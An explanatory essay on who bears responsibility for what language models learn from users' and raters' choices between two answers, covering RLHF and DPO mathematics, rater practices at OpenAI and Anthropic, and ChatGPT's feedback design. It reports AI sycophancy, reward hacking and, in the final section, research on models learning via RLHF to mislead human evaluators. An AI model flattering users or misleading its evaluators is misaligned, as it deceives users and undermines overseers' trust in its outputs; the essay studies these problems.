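# Who is responsible for what a model learns from users' choices between two answers

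## How choices between two answers change a model, and what responsibility means

Chatbots such as ChatGPT sometimes show a user two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Companies also pay people to make such judgements. Developers use these choices to train new models and to compare a candidate model with the current one. The best-known training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes a language model more likely to give the kind of answer that people chose, and it did much to turn programs that merely continued a text into assistants that follow instructions. It can also teach a model other behaviour that people reward, such as flattery. Many people influence the resulting model, and there is no agreement on who is responsible when it misleads or harms someone. The dispute is partly technical, about how much influence each person had, and partly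 ethical and legal.

### From a click to a trained model

The developer of a language model is the organisation that trains it. The developer first trains the model to predict text using a very large body of writing, then trains it on examples of good answers, and then uses comparisons between answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way of doing this last step. The model produces two answers to a prompt, and a person picks one. A second model learns from many such picks to score answers, and the developer then trains the first model to produce answers that score highly.

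Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, illustrate the start of this sequence with a request to suggest a drink. One answer suggests coffee and the other tea. Someone reads both and picks coffee. The record of this comparison contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one, but usually not why the person chose it or how strongly they preferred it. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, asked its early raters to mark each preference on an eight-point scale, but for training it kept only which answer they preferred, as Nathan Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF. Lambert adds that the chosen answer may still be poor. Both may be wrong, and the person may have picked the one that was less wrong or just clearer.

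The developer then trains a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that reduces a prompt and an answer to one number. Write rA for the score of answer A and rB for the score of answer B. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the scores with people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula.

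The reward model can score any answer to any prompt, including prompts on which nobody has voted. A choice about drinks can therefore very slightly shift the answers that other people get about something else. The score also combines many influences into a single number. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, length, the annotator's culture and the design of the screen among them.

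Reinforcement learning comes last. The language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less so. Without some restraint this can go badly. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains, the model can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that score well only because the reward model makes mistakes about them. Researchers call this reward hacking. Developers guard against it by subtracting a penalty for departing from the starting model, so that training maximises

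average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. It is zero if nothing has changed. The developer picks the number β, which sets the strength of the penalty. Its meaning depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving β.

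### What happens to a 60% majority

This maximisation problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score. We can use this formula to trace how a majority of votes changes the model.

Suppose 60% of people prefer coffee (A) to tea (B). The Bradley-Terry formula gives 60% when the gap rA − rB equals the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. If the starting model suggests the two drinks equally often, the odds of coffee against tea at the optimum are exp(0.405/β), which is 1.5 to the power 1/β. With β = 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the model suggests coffee 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, they are 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the model suggests coffee about 98% of the time and tea only about 2%. The people,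 their votes and the reward model are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from β, which the voters didn't choose.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general result and report that developers and researchers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. In their example, β = 0.1 turns an 80% majority into 99.9999%. The table applies the same formula to three majorities, again with a starting model that gives both answers equally often.

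| Share of people who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | practically 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | practically 100% |

If the developer removes the penalty, a 51% majority is enough to make the model give A every time. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case "preference collapse" and stress that the distortion persists even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. This matters for responsibility because neither better measurement of what people want nor more careful voting would remove the effect.

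These figures describe an optimum that the algorithms in use only approximate. A developer can also stop training early, as Xiao and colleagues think OpenAI has done. The figures also depend on the starting model. If it had suggested coffee only one time in ten, β = 0.1 would have brought coffee to about 86% instead of 98%.

Magnifying a majority view is not always a fault, either. Rafailov and colleagues point out that nobody wants a model to assert a common misconception in half of its answers because half of the population believes it. Some disagreement between raters is also just error. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in the Anthropic dataset they trained on, and they accept that leaning towards the majority can filter out part of that noise. The argument for representing the minority is much stronger where people simply want different things, as with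 drinks or many political questions.

There are alternatives to the standard objective. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty in two, so that one setting controls how varied the answers are and another controls how close they stay to the starting model. A suitable setting reproduces people's preferences in proportion, apart from the pull of the starting model, though a compromise between this and the standard method gave the best results in their experiments. Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty with a similar aim, which cut the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41% in tests on two open models. So a developer that uses the standard objective with a small β has decided how completely majorities win, whether or not anyone there saw it that way.

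Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimization (DPO), reaches the same target without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Since the exact solution gives the best probabilities from the rewards, one can also work back from the probabilities to the rewards. The reward of an answer equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for A and B, so it cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other. The Bradley-Terry formula can then be written with the language model's own probabilities in place of rewards, and training adjusts these directly to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get the largest corrections. In the drinks example, the condition becomes β × ln(odds of A) = ln 1.5, so the odds are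 again 1.5 to the power 1/β. The developer still has to choose β when using DPO.

### Ratings of a single answer

Many products show a user one answer and let them rate it with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart, instead of asking them to compare two. When one person compares two answers to the same prompt at the same moment, only the answers differ. A thumbs-up in one conversation and a thumbs-down in another may instead reflect a harder question or a worse day. But a thumbs-down can show that an answer was bad, while a comparison between two bad answers still produces a winner.

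Developers can train on such ratings in several ways. They can pair a highly rated answer with a poorly rated answer to the same prompt. They can use an algorithm built for one-directional labels, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which Lambert mentions in connection with thumbs. Or they can turn the ratings into a score and use it in reinforcement learning alongside other scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the use of this last method for ChatGPT. The company rates each answer with a set of reward signals, and in one update it added a signal based on users' thumbs. A reward signal is any score that makes some answers more likely in training and others less likely. Comparisons and thumbs both end up as reward signals, so cases about thumbs and hearts are relevant to choices between two answers.

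A user's choice between two answers can also change what the public gets without being used in training. Lambert notes that some applications train on users' side-by-side choices, while others only use them to evaluate models. OpenAI lists such choices among the measures it examines in an A/B test, in which it looks at how a small number of users react to a new version before deciding whether to launch it. A user who picks the left-hand answer usually can't know whether the click will be used for training or evaluation.

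### What the developer decides

The developer decides whose choices to collect and how to use them. OpenAI's InstructGPT project, an early and influential use of RLHF, tended to reject raters who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time, according to Coyne (2026) in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. The developer also decides whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the answers to it. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with raising this overlap as a possible source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of truth or of the user's interest. Someone who has just stated an opinion may prefer an answer that confirms it, while a third person has less of a stake. When ChatGPT shows two answers side by side, it asks the person who wrote the prompt to choose between them.

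The developer also decides what to ask. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which is more accurate?" can produce different winners from the same pair. If the scale has no middle option, people who see no difference must still pick a winner. Paid raters get written instructions that settle much of how they should choose.

The developer then has to combine the replies. Suppose ten people judge the coffee and tea answers and six pick coffee. If the developer keeps all ten votes, the reward model learns to reproduce a 60% preference for coffee, and the best-fitting gap between the two scores is 0.405. A developer that records only the majority verdict discards the four votes for tea before β has any effect. If it does this for every such pair, the best-fitting gap grows without limit.

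Coyne argues that the right way to combine raters' judgements depends on what the judgements are for. Raters may stand in for the designers, applying the designers' view to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public, to settle how the system should behave. A majority verdict suits stand-ins well enough, since their disagreement is mostly noise, but it discards the information a developer needs to find out how a community divides. Coyne finds that developers seldom state which role they have in mind, and that some projects mix them.

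Small changes in the weight of each signal can reverse a result. Suppose users' reactions favour A by 0.405, while a separate signal for factual accuracy favours B by 0.3. If the developer adds the two, A leads by 0.105, and with β = 0.1 and an evenly divided starting model, the trained model gives A about 74% of the time. If the developer halves the weight of users' reactions, B leads and A's share drops to about 27%. These figures are invented, but OpenAI describes the same mechanism when it writes that the set of reward signals "and their relative weighting" shapes the finished model's behaviour.

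Finally, someone must decide whether to release the model. A/B tests, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the opinions of staff who have tried the model inform that decision but don't determine it.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Lambert calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and he says in his lecture that the link between the data and the finished model's behaviour is largely unaudited. Nobody outside the companies knows how much the latest systems rely on human judgement rather than judgement by other AI models. These gaps limit how confidently anyone can trace a particular fault to users' choices.

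### The four parties

Besides the developer, the parties that matter here are raters, deployers and users. Raters are people the developer pays, often through a specialised data company, to judge answers according to the developer's instructions. A deployer is the organisation that offers the model to the public. OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT, whereas a firm that builds a tutoring service on another company's model is only a deployer. Users use the product, and some judge its answers without pay. The user who votes is usually not the one who is harmed, and the harm may come months and several versions of the model after the vote.

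The model itself is not among the candidates for responsibility. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) start from the view, held by most writers, that an AI system cannot be legally or morally responsible for anything. No legal system treats one as a person. Philosophers who deny that it is a moral agent give various reasons, such as its lack of consciousness or understanding. Porter and colleagues argue that it does not act voluntarily, because it cannot choose to refrain from what it does. Companies, by contrast, are persons in law, and Porter and colleagues also treat them as capable of moral responsibility, which they understand as ultimately the responsibility of the people in them.

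### Four meanings of "responsible"

People who argue about these parties' responsibility often mean different things by the word. Porter and colleagues distinguish four senses, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

The broadest sense of responsibility is causal. A party is causally responsible for an outcome if it was a cause of it, even if not the only or main one. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. When a chatbot's flattery encourages someone in a bad decision, the developer's weighting of signals, the deployer's launch and the user's own prompt can all pass this test. Raters and voting users pass it as groups, but it is harder to say whether a single vote among many thousands does.

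A person can cause something without being to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that there was no reason to expect. That person may well be blameless. Philosophers usually name two conditions for blame, control and knowledge. Porter and colleagues take control to mean that the party could in practice have chosen not to cause the outcome, and knowledge to mean that it did not act in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. They add that blame also requires a failure to meet some duty or standard of care, since someone can knowingly and freely cause a bad result for good reasons.

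A user who picks one of two answers controls only that choice. The user may know that the company collects these choices but not that the choices could make the model more flattering to other people. Paid raters know that their judgements are used for training, but they follow someone else's rules and do not see how the developer combines the results. The developer controls the weighting, β and the release, so the argument about its responsibility is mostly about what it knew.

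The role of knowledge in responsibility is philosophically difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists awareness of what one is doing, of its moral significance, of its consequences and, more controversially, of an alternative. It then describes John, who presses what he thinks is a light switch but starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she breaks an arm. His mistake seems to excuse him, but perhaps not if he works at the gym and threw away the operating booklet unread. Most philosophers hold that ignorance excuses a person only partly, or not at all, when the person is to blame for it. A developer that had reason to test a model for flattery but launched it without doing so is in a similar position.

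Writers disagree about how far this reasoning reaches. Michael Zimmerman has defended a strict view, on which people are to blame for their ignorance only if it results from an earlier act or omission that they knew at the time was wrong. On this view, if nobody at a company ever consciously thought "we ought to test for this", there may be nobody to blame. Others reply that a belief can be enough even if the person isn't consciously thinking about it, since people could otherwise escape blame by deliberately not thinking. This second view fits ordinary judgements about organisations better, and it is closer to the "reasonable foreseeability" that Porter and colleagues adopt. Even so, there may be harms for which nobody meets both conditions, which is known as a responsibility gap.

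Responsibility can also mean a duty that comes with a role and exists before anything has gone wrong. A developer may have a duty to test for foreseeable harms, to withdraw a faulty model and to put right what it can. Such duties do not depend on blame, since a company that could not have foreseen a fault still has reason to repair it once it learns of it. They need not depend on causation either. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) mentions forms of responsibility that arise from social norms and expectations and do not always involve causation. A deployer that had no part in training may still have a duty to warn its users. Porter and colleagues add conditions for assigning duties fairly, including that the party can carry out the task and that it does not clash with the party's other tasks. By that standard, it would be unreasonable to make a user who wants help with a letter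 responsible for the character of next year's model.

The remaining sense of responsibility is legal liability, which means exposure to punishment or to an order to pay compensation. The law sets its own conditions for it. In common-law countries, a claimant in negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm within the scope of that duty. Strict liability for defective products does not require proof of fault. An employer can be liable for its employees' wrongs, which could matter for raters on a developer's own staff.

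Liability can therefore fall on a party that deserves little blame instead of one that deserves more. Porter and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Investigators documented engineering failures at the company, and the safety driver had also been negligent. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, bore criminal liability.

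## Paid raters and ChatGPT users: what each is told

How much people understand and control the effect of their choice depends largely on how the company sets it up. A paid rater and a ChatGPT user can see the same two answers and pick the same one, but the rater may have pages of guidance on what makes an answer better, while the user has a single question. Two papers from 2022, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic, describe the raters' side in detail, but both predate ChatGPT and are now dated. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose values and training data, OpenAI has not said any more about how it recruited or prepared raters for GPT-4 and later work.

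### OpenAI's raters in 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from its earlier model GPT-3. The company hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates first took a test in which they flagged text likely to provoke strong negative feelings and ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared both sets of judgements with their own. The researchers also marked candidates' answers to delicate prompts out of seven and asked for which topics and cultural groups they could recognise sensitive speech.

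The researchers used "soft cutoffs" of 75% for agreement with them and a mark of six for the written answers, then made the final selection subjectively.

Disagreement among the contractors who were hired was harder to see, because OpenAI saved money by having only one contractor judge most comparisons. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If the split were the same for every pair, about 84% would favour one answer and 16% the other, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. A single contractor would then record the minority's choice about one time in six, and nothing in the data would show it. Contractors also ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and OpenAI broke each ranking down into pairs, so 36 comparisons could reflect one person's taste in one sitting.

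OpenAI also hired contractors who did not take the test, and it did not train on their judgements. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the screened contractors did. Unless the unscreened contractors had easier pairs to judge, screening for agreement with the researchers did not make contractors more likely to agree with one another.

The contractors worked from detailed written instructions, which the researchers revised during the project, and could ask questions in a shared chat room. The instructions covered helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. While collecting training data, the researchers told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluation of the models, they told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". A contractor who followed the instructions could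 therefore prefer one answer during data collection and the other during evaluation. The researchers did not put harmlessness first in training because that would have meant deciding which requests a model should refuse, and they left that to later work.

Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues describe whose preferences the model learned. They name the contractors, who were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and themselves, because they wrote the instructions and settled the difficult cases. OpenAI's customers also had an influence, since they supplied about 80% of the prompts in the comparison data used for training. A customer may want something that its own users don't, such as a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible. For most of the project, OpenAI picked its customers from a waiting list that it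 had started with its own employees. The researchers do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

### Anthropic's raters in 2022

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wanted to test a training method, not to define "helpful" and "harmless", so they mostly let raters interpret these words "as they see fit". They recruited people in the United States through Upwork and Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Instead of testing everyone, they looked at the 20 or so most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. They ended up with about 30 "select" workers.

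Anthropic banned a small number of these workers for very low-quality data but did not remove anyone for disagreeing with the researchers. When the researchers later compared their own judgements with the workers' on about 320 examples, agreement was about 63%, which the researchers called poor.

Two people who pick at random between two answers agree half of the time, so raw percentages overstate how well raters agree. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, Anthropic's 63% becomes 0.26 and OpenAI's 72.6% becomes 0.45. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic measured agreement between workers and researchers, OpenAI measured it among contractors, and some conversations are harder to judge than others. Anthropic ran into this last problem when it asked workers to review one another's conversations. Those who often discussed difficult topics tended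 to get lower agreement scores, so a strict filter might have removed some of the people doing the hardest work.

The workers also had more guidance than "as they see fit" suggests. Anthropic told them that lying isn't helpful and gave them sample answers with comments on what was good or bad about each. It warned them to be very suspicious of web links, because the model often made links up. Researchers talked to the select workers daily on the messaging service Slack and discussed difficult cases with them.

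The detailed instructions asked workers to check facts, but Bai and colleagues write that they did not expect much checking, and the workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work. A written criterion is therefore weak evidence of what raters rewarded, and a developer that expects raters to ignore part of its instructions can hardly blame them for doing so.

Anthropic told its workers to press a button near the middle of the scale if two answers were equally good or bad, especially if both had serious problems. The researchers left the weakest preferences out of the training data. Some workers could also edit an answer. Anthropic then recorded a comparison between the edited version and the original, assuming the edited version was better.

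A click did not always count in favour of an answer, because its meaning depends on what the developer does with it afterwards. In one part of the project, workers tried to provoke the model into saying harmful things and then chose the more harmful of two answers, which the researchers treated as the worse one. The workers knew this from their instructions.

### The question ChatGPT users get

ChatGPT users take no test and get no written instructions. Judging by what people have copied onto OpenAI's public forum, the company has worded its question in at least two ways, neither of which includes a criterion for choosing. The user who started the thread *Stupid Feature* saw "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." Another user, in *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, saw "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT", followed by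 the same question.

The wordings also give users different impressions of what their choice is for. Users who read about "a new version" may reasonably think OpenAI is comparing two models, while those who read that their choice will make ChatGPT better aren't told how it will do so.

It is not obvious to users that they can reject both answers. *Stupid Feature* is a complaint about having to choose between two answers that were both totally wrong and, on another occasion, two that were practically identical. Other users avoid choosing. The user who objects to testing "for free" deletes the chat whenever the question appears, and David Young writes in *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data* that he often skips both answers when he is short of time. He also asks OpenAI for a comment field and a way to signal that both answers were poor, so he evidently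 had neither.

OpenAI has offered an option closer to a tie elsewhere. In May 2023, ChatGPT users who asked for a second attempt at an answer could mark the new one as better, worse or the same, according to *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024), a study of ChatGPT's feedback buttons.

Some users complain that they were asked to vote without being able to judge the answers. In *Incorrect use of UI/UX when choosing "Which response do you prefer?"*, a programmer explains that clicking anywhere in the box around an answer counted as a vote, so users could not copy the code and test it first. Such a vote can only reflect how the code looks. Young reports that his tablet cut off the edges of both answers, and that he sometimes picked one at random.

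Random clicks weaken a preference without reversing it. Suppose 80% of users prefer A, but 30% of voters click at random. A then gets 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50%, or 71% of the votes. A habit that many users share, such as choosing whichever answer finishes loading first, would be worse because it could make the less popular answer win.

Forum posts are good evidence of what some users saw when they voted. But they come from people annoyed enough to write them, and they can't be used to tell how common these problems are or whether OpenAI has since fixed them. None of the posters had anything like the sample answers that Anthropic gave its workers, or a researcher to ask.

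### Feedback after an opt-out

According to OpenAI's help-centre article *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out. If a user who has opted out gives feedback on an answer, however, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. The article's example of feedback is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which rates a single answer, and it does not mention choices between two answers.

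The rule probably covers choices between two answers as well. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings only as an example ("for instance"), and one version of the side-by-side question describes users as "giving feedback". Someone who opted out to keep a conversation private could then release all of it by clicking on the left-hand answer to get on with a task. Neither wording that users copied onto the forum includes a warning about this. But the rule refers to users who "choose to provide feedback", and people who saw no way to skip the question might well deny that they had chosen to.

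Another version of the same policy, on OpenAI's main website, leaves out the exception for feedback. The text, updated in March 2026, explains the opt-out and promises that OpenAI will not train on new conversations afterwards. A careful user could read the whole page and wrongly conclude that the opt-out also covers feedback.

OpenAI says it does not train on conversations in Temporary Chat, a mode in which ChatGPT does not keep the conversation in the user's history. Young was using this mode to talk about a parent's illness when ChatGPT gave him two answers to choose between. OpenAI does not explain whether its exception for feedback applies to temporary chats.

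OpenAI trains on individual users' data by default, but on business customers' data only if they opt in. Customers who build on OpenAI's models can opt in by giving feedback in the Playground, its page for trying the models out, so giving feedback works as a form of consent there too.

Permission to train on a conversation is also different from using the vote itself. OpenAI could train a model on the text of a chat and ignore which answer the user picked, or it could use the pick as a pairwise comparison, as the previous section described. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which Cooper and Zafiroglu cite, the company used ChatGPT users' feedback on factually wrong answers, together with comparisons it had labelled separately, to train reward models. OpenAI doesn't say in that report, or in its 2025 account of thumbs and A/B tests, whether it trains directly on users' side-by-side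 choices, and the message "Your choice will help make ChatGPT better" would be true in either case.

Users are left to guess how their feedback is used. When someone on the forum asked *What's the purpose of thumbs up/down feedback?*, another user replied that OpenAI did not train on it directly and that the buttons were there to make customers feel good, but added that nobody really knew. OpenAI's 2025 account shows that the company did train on this feedback directly for at least one update.

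### Google AI Studio and Claude

Google runs a similar vote in AI Studio, a website where people try out its models and build software with them. Users occasionally see two answers to their prompt and choose the one they prefer, again without being given a criterion. But Google's *Feedback* page is much more specific than OpenAI's about what happens to the data. Google records the conversation, any uploaded files, both answers, the vote, and the model and settings used for each answer. It tells users that feedback is voluntary and that they should not give any on conversations containing sensitive, confidential or personal information.

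Google also says its purposes are to provide, improve and develop its products and its "machine learning technologies". That is broad enough to include training on the votes, though Google doesn't explicitly say it does so. The warning about sensitive material helps users who read it before voting, but someone shown two answers in the middle of a task may never open the page.

Cooper and Zafiroglu report that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and Google's chatbot, Gemini, had feedback features similar to ChatGPT's in 2024. They studied only ChatGPT in detail, so their work does not show how Anthropic words its requests to users or what it does with the replies.

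### What users can't say with a button

In May 2023 Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, recruited through social media, online forums and a site that pays research participants. About 76% had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and 63% had judged a second attempt at an answer, but only 29% had written a comment. The sample was young, and 41% had used AI or data science tools in some depth before ChatGPT, so the percentages do not describe users in general. The survey also predates the side-by-side question, which Cooper and Zafiroglu say was in the interface by May 2024. The results are still relevant to that question because choosing between two answers without commenting gives as little explanation as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

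They combine the survey with an analysis of the interface, using a framework that examines which actions a design makes necessary, easy, difficult or impossible. Clicking a thumb is easy, but users have no way to discuss an answer with each other before rating it. People have to use ChatGPT before they can rate it, so those who are affected by it but don't use it have no say through these ratings. Users also can't change their feedback later, a limit one user raised in the forum thread *Option to revert my rate to the response*. Someone who approves of a confident answer and learns a week later that it was wrong can't correct their rating, although their feedback would be most informative then.

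Cooper and Zafiroglu also argue that the design steers people towards comments on performance and away from social and ethical concerns. Among the 152 respondents who had written comments, the most common main motive was wanting to contribute to AI development, and the least common of those listed was raising a social or ethical concern. The evidence for this argument is weaker, because the comment box let people write about anything and the survey had no comparison group with a different interface. Perhaps most users care more about wrong answers than about social or ethical concerns.

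The feature's history gives the argument some support. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it said it wanted to hear about harmful answers and new risks, and it ran a competition for written reports with prizes of $500 in credits. By May 2024 it had replaced the open comment box with a list of categories to pick from. Cooper and Zafiroglu conclude that OpenAI replaced the feedback it had originally asked for with feedback it could easily process. They doubt that more clicks from more people would help, and would prefer a continuing discussion between companies and the public about what these systems are for.

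### What each group could know and control

Anthropic told its workers something about training, explaining that the middle buttons would help it "avoid teaching the AI any sort of bad behavior". But raters at both companies knew much less about where an answer would end up. For a time OpenAI asked its contractors to judge whether an answer was potentially harmful, then dropped the question because it "required too much speculation" about how people would use the text. Having concluded this, OpenAI would have a weak case if it later argued that its raters should have foreseen a particular harm.

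OpenAI's raters also had limited control over what their judgements stood for. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that they usually do what the user asks, even when this could lead to harm. Contractors who put helpfulness first were following their instructions. The models also tended to hedge at length over simple questions, and the researchers suspected that this came partly from their own instruction to reward humility about what one knows. If they were right, the fault began with the instruction and the raters passed it on. This fits the role of stand-in for the designers, one of the three roles that Coyne distinguishes.

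Individual raters were also fairly replaceable. OpenAI divided its contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested how well the models predicted the choices of the group left out. The models predicted those choices correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose judgements they had been trained on. Similar people with the same instructions would have taught the reward model much the same things, but the test does not show whether this holds for people with other backgrounds or instructions.

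Responsibility is harder to judge for Anthropic's most prolific workers. If about 20 people produced 80% of the data at that stage, each supplied about 4% on average. They also had more freedom to decide what "helpful" meant. One worker who strongly preferred flattering answers could have noticeably influenced what the model learned. That worker would have had more control than one of OpenAI's contractors and far more than a ChatGPT user, but no say in how Anthropic combined the data or whether it released the model.

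ChatGPT users know better than any rater what they wanted when they wrote the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues admit that their contractors could only infer this from the text. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 78% of respondents felt confident that they could evaluate systems like ChatGPT and give feedback on them. But OpenAI gives users almost no information about how their choices will affect other people's answers. Users can decline to choose only if they notice the option to skip. They can't explain their choice, and they may not know that it could allow the whole conversation to be used for training.

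Asking users which answer they prefer, without telling them how to choose, does not make them responsible for what the model learns. The company still decides what to do with their replies, and only the company can see them all. There is a fair argument that an open question respects users. A company that told millions of people which answers to prefer would be collecting its own opinions back from them, and Anthropic had a similar reason for letting its workers define "helpful". But a company that gives users no guidance has even more reason to find out what they reward before it trains a model on their choices.

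## Experiments on what people reward when they choose

A company can find out what people reward by comparing the answers they chose with those they rejected. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) did this for part of the data that Anthropic's workers had produced for Bai and colleagues. Later experiments tested whether people can recognise a bad answer when they reward it, and how a model changes when it learns from their reactions. Several used models that are now old and small, and one used no real people.

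### Agreement with the user

Sharma and colleagues drew 15,000 pairs of answers at random from the workers' judgements of helpfulness. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the worker's choice from the labels:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(α1φ1 + α2φ2 + … + α23φ23)))

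Each φ is 1 if answer A shows more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they don't differ. Each α measures how strongly the workers' choices were associated with that feature. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the gap between the two scores broken down into features a person can read. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices the researchers had set aside for testing. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, correctly predicted about 72%.

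Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer was chosen, though not always the best. The workers also rewarded truthfulness. The effects were small, with any one feature changing an answer's chance of being chosen by at most about six percentage points, other things being equal. But training can magnify a small preference. If agreement raises an answer's chance from 50% to 56%, the standard objective with β = 0.1 turns this into about 92%, provided the two answers differ in nothing else. Real answers differ in many ways at once, so agreement alone would rarely give a trained model such a strong preference.

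The workers had held these conversations themselves, so an answer that matched the user's views also matched the views of the person choosing. That fits Schulman's suspicion about letting people judge answers to their own prompts, although Sharma and colleagues had no outside judges for comparison. Some of the effect may also be legitimate, since an answer that agrees with a user who is right should be preferred. The formula accounts for this only to the extent that GPT-4 could tell which answer was more truthful.

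Sharma and colleagues also tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user doubted a correct answer. Those assistants are long out of date, but the behaviour persists. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, while every model with further training did so to some extent.

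It is less clear how much of this comes from people's choices, because the later training includes example answers as well as preferences. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy grew while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. When they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, two of the three forms they measured became less common. They concluded that human preferences were one cause among several.

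### Wrong answers that sound right

How much a rater is to blame for rewarding a false answer depends partly on whether they could have known it was false. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 common misconceptions. A user stated each misconception and asked for a comment. Five crowd-workers then chose between an answer that corrected the user with an explanation and one that persuasively agreed. The workers could not look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions.

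The researchers had made the test hard on purpose by generating 4,096 agreeable answers for each misconception and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The workers also had no stake in the misconception, unlike a ChatGPT user who has just stated it. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeable answer higher than the explained correction 45% of the time. Over the whole set, it scored the agreeable answer higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time.

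Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch. They used two tasks for which they knew the correct result. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five paid evaluators with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own test cases. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements. They saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

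The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using a different reward model for each. One reward model had learned from pairwise comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public choose between answers from two models. The other had learned from people who judged arguments of this kind without a time limit. There was not enough human data for programming, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which is roughly how students check code.

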